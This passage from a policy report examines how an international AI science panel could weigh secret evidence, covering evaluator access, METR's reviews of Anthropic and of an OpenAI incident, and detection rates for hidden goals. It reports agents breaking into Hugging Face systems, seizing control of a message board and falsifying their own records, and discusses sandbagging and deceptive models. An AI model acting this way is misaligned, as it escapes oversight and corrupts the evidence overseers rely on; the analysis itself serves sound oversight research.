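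The panel could instead have two American members read the American evidence and two Chinese members read the Chinese evidence. Each pair could then tell their colleagues whether anything they had read contradicted the draft. The pairs could not compare what they had read, and their members would face prosecution at home for revealing too much. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but a clearance would put them under a legal obligation to one government. Readers in Washington and Beijing might also give little weight to assurances from the other country's scientists about that country's secrets.

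Governments could avoid clearances by submitting data to all 40 members, as they did with fallout data. A state would have to assume that anything 40 people from 37 countries read would reach its rivals, so it would submit only what it was nearly willing to publish. States would be least likely to submit the secrets that could most change the panel's conclusions. The panel might still gain something, because a government may not bother to publish results that it doesn't mind sharing, and a common format would make results from different countries comparable.

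Access to company evidence would be easier, since members of any nationality can sign a confidentiality agreement. A company could still refuse to show technical details to citizens of some countries, and export controls might require it to. An agreement's terms could also stop members from disclosing what they had agreed to. The secret agreement that Roche offered Cochrane's reviewers would have barred them from telling readers what they had promised.

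### A cleared subgroup or a confidential annex

The founding resolution lets the panel set up working groups as needed and does not mention confidential evidence. A small subgroup could therefore probably read secret material under the present rules, as long as the subject was not military. The other members would then have to decide what they could sign without having seen that material.

The UN panel could follow the cryptography committee's example. Three of the committee's members lacked full clearance, yet the whole committee endorsed the report, and only the 13 cleared members made the statement about the classified briefings. All 40 members of the UN panel could endorse the sentence "Published experiments do not show that AI systems can carry out this attack without human help." Five of them could add that they had read unpublished results from one government and saw no reason to change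 the conclusion. The other 35 could confirm that their colleagues had made this statement and explain how the panel had chosen the five, but they could not vouch for the statement's truth. The panel's rule of broad consensus would allow this.

Such a statement can reveal a secret when the subgroup stops making it. If five members confirmed the sentence about the attack in 2027 but declined to confirm it in 2028, other governments would conclude that a system had succeeded in the meantime. A state with a secret to protect would foresee this and might refuse access or insist that the subgroup never comment on single capabilities. Pake's assurance revealed little because it covered the basic conclusions of a report of several hundred pages. A more precise assurance helps policymakers more, but it also reveals more to rivals.

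The subgroup could reduce this problem by commenting only before publication. Its members could propose wording that claims no more than the published evidence supports, as a government delegate who knows of a secret result could. Their colleagues could accept this wording without trusting anyone's account of the files. If the subgroup did this wherever the draft went beyond the published evidence, the changes would not show which sentences the files contradicted. The panel would learn nothing new about what AI systems can do, but it would be less likely to publish a false sentence.

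A confidential annex would let a subgroup write down its reasons. The test-ban committee did this in a classified version for American officials, who owned the secrets and had asked for the advice. But the UN panel reports to 193 governments. An annex sent to all of them would soon stop being secret, and the owner of the evidence would learn little from an annex sent only to it. An annex would work better for dangerous details that no state owns, such as how testers got a commercial model to give advice on growing a virus. The panel could send it to national health or security agencies that needed it.

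Members who had not read the annex would need a rule for deciding which findings to endorse. They could endorse any finding that the published evidence was enough to support. The panel should attribute findings that depended on the annex to the members who had read it.

The General Assembly could write such rules into the panel's mandate during its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, when it may reconsider the terms of reference. The rules could say whether the panel may receive confidential evidence, who may read it and how the report must disclose that they have read it. The Assembly could also ask governments to submit their AI test results, as it asked them to submit radiation data in 1955. But the panel would still depend on governments to comply, and it would have no evidence like fallout to check their answers about a secret model.

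## Relying on evaluators who have seen what the panel cannot

Panel members who can't read secret evidence may be able to cite somebody who has. A trusted outsider examines the evidence under an agreement with its holder and publishes a result, which the panel can use like any other published source. Scientists studying the ozone layer got some of their figures this way in the 1970s and 1980s. Outside evaluators now examine some of AI companies' unpublished evidence on similar terms.

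### Adding up secret production figures

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. To estimate the damage, they needed to know how much CFC gas factories had made. Each manufacturer knew its own output but had commercial reasons to hide it from competitors.

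The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, asked the accounting firm Alexander Grant & Company to act as a go-between. Manufacturers sent their questionnaires directly to the accountants, who added up the answers and published only the totals. The association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) reports that 20 companies, including du Pont, Hoechst and Imperial Chemical Industries, together made 633 million pounds of CFC-11 and 775 million pounds of CFC-12 in 1981.

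The association submitted the totals to the Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which assessed the research. UNEP had also asked governments for production figures, and it published their answers in one document with the industry's totals up to 1978. The industry kept reporting totals for years, and a later series, AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, covers ten gases.

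The accountants protected the companies' secrets but wrote that they had not tried to verify the questionnaires independently, so their involvement did not make the answers more accurate. Scientists could check the answers another way, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure them. If the companies had hidden much of their output, the air would have contained more of the gases than the reported figures could explain. Researchers have since used this kind of comparison to detect emissions of three other CFCs that leaks from old equipment could not account for.

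The pooled total was also much more precise than the estimates for producers who stayed out of the pool. From the companies' own estimates of error, the accountants calculated that the total for CFC-12 since 1931 was accurate to about 1%. For the Soviet Union, they had only the figures published for 1968 to 1975, when production grew by 18% a year, and they assumed that it had kept growing at this rate. This put CFC-12 production in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe at 214 million pounds in 1981, more than a fifth of the world total. Earlier calculations had assumed 3% growth after 1975, which would have put it at about 94 million. The accountants entered China's production as zero, although the industry knew that China made both gases.

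CFC manufacturers also read the category "hermetically sealed" more broadly than the scientists who relied on it. The scientists needed to know how soon the gas would escape, and a household refrigerator holds its CFCs for about 12 years, while other cooling equipment loses them in about four. According to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982), American manufacturers had put 72 million pounds of CFC-12 in the long-lasting category for 1976. The Rand Corporation, a research institute that had studied how customers used the gas, put the figure for household refrigerators and freezers at 6 million pounds.

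### Why a single decisive result is different

Pooling suited CFCs because the ozone layer responds to the total, so nobody studying it needed to know which company made each tonne. Pooling also needs enough contributors to hide each one's figures. In the accountants' separate entry for India and Argentina, only two Indian companies remained after the Argentine ones closed in 1979. If those two had supplied their own figures, each could have subtracted its output from the total and learned the other's.

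Some evidence about AI takes the same form. An accountant could ask developers how many agents they had run, for how many hours, and how often an agent had accessed a system it was not supposed to. The totals would give a rate of incidents without showing which company had the most. No panel can calculate that rate from the published cases. The developers would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, or they would repeat the manufacturers' confusion over refrigerators. Companies that refused to take part would be missing from the total, as China was.

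Pooling test results works badly for dangerous capabilities. Suppose five developers test their newest models on the same set of cyberattacks, and the models succeed in 5%, 6%, 8%, 9% and 72% of attempts. Governments that saw only the average, 20%, would underestimate the model they most needed to know about. An accountant could publish the highest score, but so few companies build frontier models that competitors might soon guess whose it was. If only one project has the capability, there is nothing to pool its results with, so somebody has to examine that system and publish a judgement about it.

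### How much an evaluator needs to see

Judging an AI system requires more access than checking someone's arithmetic. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's weights and internal activity, and can train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as training data, documentation and internal results. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading companies' closed models had been mostly black-box.

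Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box access is too little. A model can receive so many possible inputs that auditors mostly find the failures they thought to look for. Auditors can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it, so they may credit the model with a refusal that came from the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can give a model extra training to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show.

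*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder view. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes its advantages. The auditor examines the actual system, the method works on any model, and the developer runs less risk of a leak. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough. Black-box tests may be enough to find out how a chatbot treats its customers, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

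Casper and colleagues also proposed a compromise in which auditors could run any analysis they liked on the developer's machines but could not copy the weights. They concluded that under any arrangement, readers can't interpret an audit properly unless the auditors disclose what access they had. A statement such as "independent evaluators found no dangerous capabilities" is therefore nearly useless to a panel without a description of what the evaluators were able to do.

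The UK's AI Security Institute is unusual among evaluators because it belongs to a government. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, and developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. Its December 2025 trends report drew on tests of more than 30 systems, but mostly described how abilities had grown across the field instead of giving results for named models. A panel can use these pooled results to judge the pace of progress, but not to find out which model was ahead. The institute also chooses which results to publish, and its government may have reasons to withhold findings about cyberattacks or weapons. The International AI Safety Report would also have difficulty grading the institute's findings, because part of the report's secretariat works there.

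### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, whose measurements of AI agents both AI panels use, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a review published in October, METR (2025) received both the full and the redacted drafts and asked for further unpublished evidence. Its reviewers judged that the redactions were justified on balance, so readers of the public version at least had the opinion of someone who had read the missing passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model might work against its developer or users. The reviewers again read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

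The most instructive case is a May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

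METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in this survey. The most reassuring answer an employee could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the answers could not show that the chance was very low. Five employees first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

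A panel working from the public report could have criticised the answer scale if it had known the wording, but it could not have discovered the missing answer. The reviewers' overall judgement was easy to misreport because they agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought its evidence was inadequate to establish this. In the summary of the original review, METR (2026) stated that its reviewers would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if they had relied on the company's evidence alone. They agreed because METR had run its own tests of the model and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

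A panel that cited METR's agreement as confirmation of Anthropic's evidence would have gotten the review backwards. METR also could not have used its outside evidence to assess a model that had never left the company, because the public would not have used that model. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, or Anthropic's separate sections on chemical and biological weapons.

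Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could ask for redactions, which METR was free to mention, but asked for none. It also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements. How much such a veto weakens an endorsement depends on what else the panel knows.

Suppose a reviewer endorses a sound risk report 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a panel that started with even odds would be 75% sure that the report was sound. The company's power to veto reviews doesn't change this if the panel knows that the company commissioned only one, because a company has no reason to veto praise. But if the company could secretly commission five independent reviews and veto the unfavourable ones, an unsound report would receive at least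 one endorsement 83% of the time. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1.2, and the panel would be only 55% sure.

Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, while the work was under way, that it was reviewing the report. This matters to a panel because a vetoed review would have been visibly missing, like a missing result in a register of tests. The possibility of a veto may still influence the reviewers' wording, since they know the company has to accept the text, and no one can calculate by how much.

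Outside review is also not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report.

### Six days at OpenAI

After AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

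OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. They could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. Their private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

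METR has set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder reported. The investigators at OpenAI had some of it:

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, which covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
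| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

The selection of transcripts improved during the investigation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped.

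The investigators then tested whether they had nearly all the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If OpenAI had left out many of the agents, many of the messages would have had no matching transcript. Other evaluators could use this method whenever a company holds two linked records of the same events, because a company that wanted to hide something would have to remove it from both without leaving a mismatch.

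By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained enough control over the system that stored it to change or delete messages. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected their data but could not rule it out. Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. Evaluators of AI systems therefore have to ask whether the system altered the evidence, as well as whether the company did.

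The volume of records created another weakness. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimated that the share of agents that had shown an interest in tampering with their own transcripts was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones.

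OpenAI did not pay METR but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR acknowledged that the investigators knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. In aviation, by contrast, official accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to begin.

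OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check their claims. Redwood Research posted the joint account on its own site as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR and Redwood versions report the same work, so a panel that cited all three would have two sources, one of them OpenAI.

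### Staying inside the company, or working for it

A six-day visit can answer questions about a known incident, but it is a poor way to learn of problems the company has not announced. An evaluator who worked permanently inside a company might notice that staff had dropped a test or changed a threshold, and could ask for records before anyone deleted them. But daily contact might make the evaluator more sympathetic to the company's staff. A panel would benefit only if the evaluator's contract allowed publication without the company's approval, or at least allowed the evaluator to say publicly that the company had refused approval.

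A company could also hire an auditor. Companies already pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors accept this partly because the law sets out what those auditors must examine and courts can hold them liable for negligence. An AI auditor without similar duties would depend on its client for both information and income. METR depends on companies for information but takes no payment for its assessments, so a panel should ordinarily give more weight to its reassurances than to a paid auditor's. The panel need not discount a paid auditor's criticism in the same way, because the auditor had a financial reason not to publish it.

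### Proving a result without showing the model

Some technical methods would let a panel rely less on anybody's honesty. A secure enclave, for example, is a protected part of a processor meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran. A developer could load its model into the enclave and an evaluator could load her test questions. Only the score would come out, so the developer would not see the questions and the evaluator would not see the weights.

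In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 inside a secure enclave. The method worked, but Meta had already published the model's weights, so there was nothing secret to protect. The developer would usually own the machine, which is a problem because in the same year other academics extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap equipment to the computer's memory. A neutral data centre would be a safer place for the test, if the developer agreed to send its weights there.

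A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of the special chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, runs the model on a question and computes a short proof. Anyone can use the proof to confirm that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer, without learning anything else about the weights. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reported generating a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

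At 15 minutes per answer, a 1,000-question test would take about ten days on the same equipment, which might be acceptable for an important result. But frontier models are probably many times larger, and a single agent in the OpenAI incident could produce millions of tokens. Proofs for long agent runs on these models therefore look impractical for now, although faster methods may change this.

Both techniques prove that a particular calculation took place. They can't show that the questions were good, that the model performed as well as it could, or that the company uses the same model internally, and they don't solve the problem of hidden tests. They would be most useful if an outsider chose the questions, because the fingerprint would prove that the developer had not swapped the model afterwards. A panel could then be almost certain that the score was genuine, but would still need scientific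 judgement to interpret it.

### Grading what evaluators report

The IPCC rates evidence that its authors and reviewers can read. When records are secret, a panel can read an evaluator's report on them but not the records themselves. Rating the report like an ordinary study would overstate what the panel knows, and ignoring it would discard some of the best evidence available.

A panel could rate the evaluator's reasoning and its access separately. For example, it might think that a finding has a 95% chance of being right if the company supplied complete records, but only a 60% chance if the company chose which records to share. If the panel can't tell which happened and treats both as equally likely, its overall confidence should be about 78%. On the IPCC's scale, the finding falls from "very likely" to "likely". A completeness check like the one at OpenAI justifies raising that confidence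 towards 95%. The panel could also use the IPCC's conditional form and state that, if the records were complete, the finding is very likely to be right.

Different findings from the same evaluator may deserve different confidence grades. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators checked the records behind these figures against each other, so a panel could report them with high confidence. Their view that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked relies more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, so medium confidence seems fairer. The panel could conclude nothing from this investigation about whether such behaviour is common at OpenAI, because that question was out of scope.

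An evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The three without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. METR and its critics can test those models without permission, so a panel can treat the results as ordinary published research. For most closed models, METR needs a company's cooperation, and it has also advised developers on the safety policies that their risk reports are meant to fulfil. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but several favourable reviews from one organisation, all based on evidence from one company, should count as little more than a single line of evidence.

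An evaluator's disagreement with the company deserves extra weight, as the cryptography committee's disagreement with the agencies did. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's survey even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, so a panel could be more confident that the survey was weak than that its conclusion was right.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic". Panels could help them develop by announcing in advance that they need each evaluator to publish a one-page statement of who chose the records, which models it could run, who paid, who could remove text or stop publication, and whether anyone had done so. Most of this would reveal nothing about the model. A panel could cite evaluations without such a statement at no more than low confidence. Developers that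 wanted favourable findings taken seriously would then have a reason to let evaluators publish one.

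## What a panel could say about a secret project's safety claim

Outside evaluators can only report on a developer that gives them access. A secret project might refuse access or keep its evaluators' reports secret. It might still announce that its work was safe, to reassure its citizens, its allies or a rival that felt threatened. Governments might then ask a scientific panel whether to believe the announcement.

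### Proposals for a state or international project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running its own project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Companies might take part as contractors, as Boeing does in defence. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress for oversight, and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials because Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. He does not mention review by outside scientists.

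*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger checks for a similar American project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at practically all mental work.) A board of technical experts would have legal authority to stop a new model's training. Before each stage, developers would have to present a safety case for continuing. One team would audit the project, another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and employees could dissent anonymously through a representative. Because these checks are internal, the public would see the documents only if the government released them.

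International proposals are just as strict about secrecy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its computers would have no connection to outside networks, and scientists who revealed classified information could go to prison. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries. It would stop building if it could not prove a model safe. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a scientific observatory like the IPCC or an auditor like the International Atomic Energy Agency could complement the consortium, but they don't say what either would be allowed to read.

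The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress. Nine founding countries would own most of the project, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. The project would encrypt its model's weights and divide the pieces among the founders, so that no country could take the model for itself. Members would need a two-thirds majority to agree on a scaling policy, the rules for when developers may build something more capable. The draft treaty requires extensive testing but doesn't provide for outside scientists to examine the results. Deploying a model would also need two thirds of the votes, but the treaty doesn't list training the next one among the decisions that do, so the United States could apparently approve that training alone if the scaling policy allowed it.

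### What the secrecy would protect

The case for secrecy is strong. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards or build on it carelessly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. The public can't check that, but a state that believed superintelligence would decide wars would surely try to penetrate them. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could withstand such an effort. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that a single project may also be easier to defend than several because it gives spies less to attack.

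Secrecy can serve safety too. A project that is ahead of its rivals can pause for some months after a worrying test result, but it loses that freedom if a rival steals the model. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model, which someone could apply to the largest models to make them far more capable.

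These reasons apply more clearly to the weights and the training methods than to the argument that the model is safe. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recommends that developers publish this argument, keep it up to date and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models under monitoring. Its author expects that otherwise a few dozen people would have to judge whether the model was trustworthy, since the White House would see every outside expert as a possible leak. He thinks publication would mostly tell China things that it already knew from spying or that would not help it go faster.

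The first half of that argument assumes that the project's security has failed. If the project were as secure as Aschenbrenner wants, its rivals would have something to learn. The second half is stronger, although a safety case would probably reveal what the model can't yet do and when the project plans to train the next one. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a compromise in which developers keep their models' capabilities private, do their safety work in the open, accept inspections and must disclose failures. A panel could use these disclosures, but each would also hint at what the model could do.

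### A hypothetical announcement

Suppose a state project announces that its newest model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, and that it is aligned well enough to do much of the work of training a larger model. The project gives three reasons: in capability tests, the model could not tamper with its successor's training without the staff noticing; alignment tests found no hidden goals; and in a year of internal use, no copy of the model broke its instructions. The project publishes nothing else.

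| Premise | What public research can settle | What only the project knows |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to tamper unnoticed | Whether such tests expose a model that underperforms on purpose | The scores, the tasks and how hard the testers tried |
| It has no hidden goals | How often published methods catch deliberately misaligned models | Which methods it used, how many tests it ran and what they found |
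| It has caused no incidents | How much a clean record of a given length can prove | How many tasks the model did and how closely staff watched |

Researchers have studied the weakness in the first premise. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that did much worse on a test unless somebody supplied a password, and another team tried to identify them. The first team also built harmless models to see whether the second would wrongly accuse them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden behaviour described below, reports that the second team could not identify the underperforming models just by sending them questions and reading the answers. A project has full access to its own model and could do much more than that, but the panel wouldn't know whether it had.

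Suppose the clean record covers 10,000 tasks. If the true incident rate were 0.03%, a record that clean would still occur about 5% of the time, so by the usual standard it rules out only higher rates. If the staff would notice only one incident in four, the limit rises to 0.12%. The model might do a million tasks while training its successor, and as many as 1,200 incidents among them would be consistent with the record. OpenAI's late discovery of the Australian portal incident suggests that imperfect monitoring is a realistic assumption. The record also provides almost no evidence against the possibility that the model behaves well only until it gets an opportunity worth taking, and training its successor might be that opportunity.

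The announcement also contains a judgement that no research can settle. "Well enough" depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a question for governments. A panel can only ask the project to state the probability it has in mind.

### Four findings, from strongest to weakest

The panel's strongest possible finding would be that a public premise of the safety claim is false. If the project wrote that it had used a published method "known to detect hidden goals reliably", but published experiments showed that the method often fails, the panel could report this with high confidence without any secret information. The model might still be aligned, but the project would have one less reason to claim that it is.

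The panel might instead find that no published method could establish the claim. This finding again requires no access, only a thorough literature search and some arithmetic. It is weaker because the project might have an unpublished method.

If the panel can work out what would make the claim true, it can publish a conditional finding, as the IPCC does. It might conclude that the chance of misalignment is below 1% if the tests catch a certain share of misaligned models, if the project reported every test, and if the version it tested is the one that will do the training. Governments that are part of the project, or negotiating with it, could use the conditions as a list of questions to ask.

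Sometimes the panel can only say that it cannot assess the claim, as WHO's advisory group did with the hypothesis of a laboratory accident. This is the right answer when the project doesn't explain what kind of tests it ran, and it is more useful if the panel also lists the documents that would change that answer.

The panel can combine these findings. It might reject what the project says about its methods, set conditions for the alignment tests and decline to assess the incident record. None of the four findings allows it to declare the claim true or the model misaligned, because either conclusion would require evidence in the project's files.

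### How much a clean result can prove

The panel can calculate what a truthful clean result would be worth without seeing the result. Suppose it puts the chance that the model is misaligned at 30% before the alignment tests. Suppose also that the tests detect 70% of misaligned models and raise a false alarm for 10% of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are misaligned and 90 of them slip through. Of the 700 aligned models, 630 get a clean result. A clean result therefore leaves a chance of misalignment of

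90 / (90 + 630) = 12.5%.

If the tests detected 90% of misaligned models, only 30 would pass, and the chance that a model with a clean result was misaligned would be about 4.5%. An alarm from the weaker test would raise the chance from 30% to 75%, but a clean result couldn't lower it below 12.5%, whatever is in the project's files. Public research therefore limits how much a secret result can show. Even if the project were honest and its result clean, the panel could say that the result doesn't justify a claim of, for example, 99% certainty. To get from 30% to below 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the tests would have to catch about 98% of misaligned models.

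The cap also depends on the starting estimate of the probability of misalignment. With a 70% detection rate, a clean result divides the odds of misalignment by three, so an estimate of 10% would fall to 3.6%, and an estimate of 50% would fall to 25%. The project's staff may have good private reasons to start lower than outsiders do.

Combining tests can also lower the cap. Two independent tests that each detected 70% would give the same 4.5% cap as one test that detected 90%. But real tests are rarely independent, so the panel needs a detection rate for the whole set of tests.

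### Published detection rates

Published detection rates come from experiments with deliberately misaligned models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta has published. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, and most had learned not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

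The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

In one way, these figures overstate what a real auditor could do, because the researchers knew the right answer. A real auditor that made ten guesses would have nobody to confirm which, if any, was right. Every model also had something to hide, so the main results don't include a false alarm rate. In other ways, the figures understate what a state project could do, because it would have a better auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and could let it work for longer.

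Another method is a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model is saying something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, whenever they asked about renting AI chips. The probe caught 94% of that model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones.

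That is the best rate here, but it dropped sharply when the model's instructions changed slightly. The model had learned to pursue its goal only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. When they described the user as on the free plan, the probe caught 2% of the same denials, no better than its rate of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model was then playing a character with no hidden goal, so its denial was in some sense sincere. They conclude that testing a model before release may reveal nothing if its dangerous character appears only in circumstances the testers didn't recreate. For the secret project, those circumstances might be the training of the larger model.

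The table applies these rates to the same 30% starting point. The first two rows assume a 10% false-alarm rate because the study's main results don't include one.

| Test | Detection | False alarms | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the best tool, all models | 58.0% | 10% (assumed) | 16.7% |
| Agent, average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 10% (assumed) | 27.0% |
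| Probe, goal active | 94% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Probe, goal inactive | 2% | 2% | 30.0% |

A panel could not rely on the best row alone. The 94% figure depends on the testers having asked about the right goal in the right circumstances, and on their having answers they knew to be honest to set the probe's threshold. The probe did worse on some other models. On one that hid its mathematical ability, it distinguished lies from honest answers only slightly better than chance.

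*Did you lie?* (2026) also raises the possibility that models trained to deceive do not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If so, some of the misses may come from badly built experiments, and the figures may understate how well the probes detect lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence of this when they showed the mathematical model an example of its own hidden behaviour, after which the probe distinguished its lies well. But the project needs to know whether the model is dangerous, and a model that does not know it would sabotage its successor could pass a lie detector while truthfully denying any such intention.

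### If the project has better methods

The cap applies only if the project's methods are no better than the published ones. They could easily be better, since the project would have hundreds of specialists, complete access to its model and AI systems doing much of the research. Secret science has been ahead of public science before. Mathematicians working for the British government devised public-key encryption some years before academics did, and the government kept their work secret until 1997.

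The panel's estimates would also become less informative over time if the project became the only developer. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training runs elsewhere above a fixed amount of computing, which they first suggested setting at 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought's draft would restrict them above 10²⁷. Outsiders would then estimate detection rates on models increasingly unlike the secret one. Stronger models might be better at hiding their goals, or their internal activity might be easier to read, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes generally detected sabotage better in larger models. In either case, a detection rate from a small public model would be a poor cap.

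The project could submit its method to a blind trial. An outside team would train a set of models, some with hidden goals and some without, and send them to the project, which would judge whether each one had a hidden goal. The panel would learn the method's detection and false alarm rates without learning how it worked. If the project caught all of 20 models with hidden goals, the panel could be 95% confident that the method detects at least 86% of models of that kind. Showing a detection rate of at least 98% with the same confidence would take about 150 such models with no misses.

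Spies would learn little from a blind trial, since the project would be studying other people's models. The larger problem is that a finding about models "of that kind" may not apply to the project's own model, which would be more capable than any the outside team could build and whose goals nobody would have planted deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately implanted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges in other ways. The trial would therefore remove the excuse that the project's methods are too secret to evaluate, but it wouldn't prove that they work on the project's own model.

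### Would it do any good?

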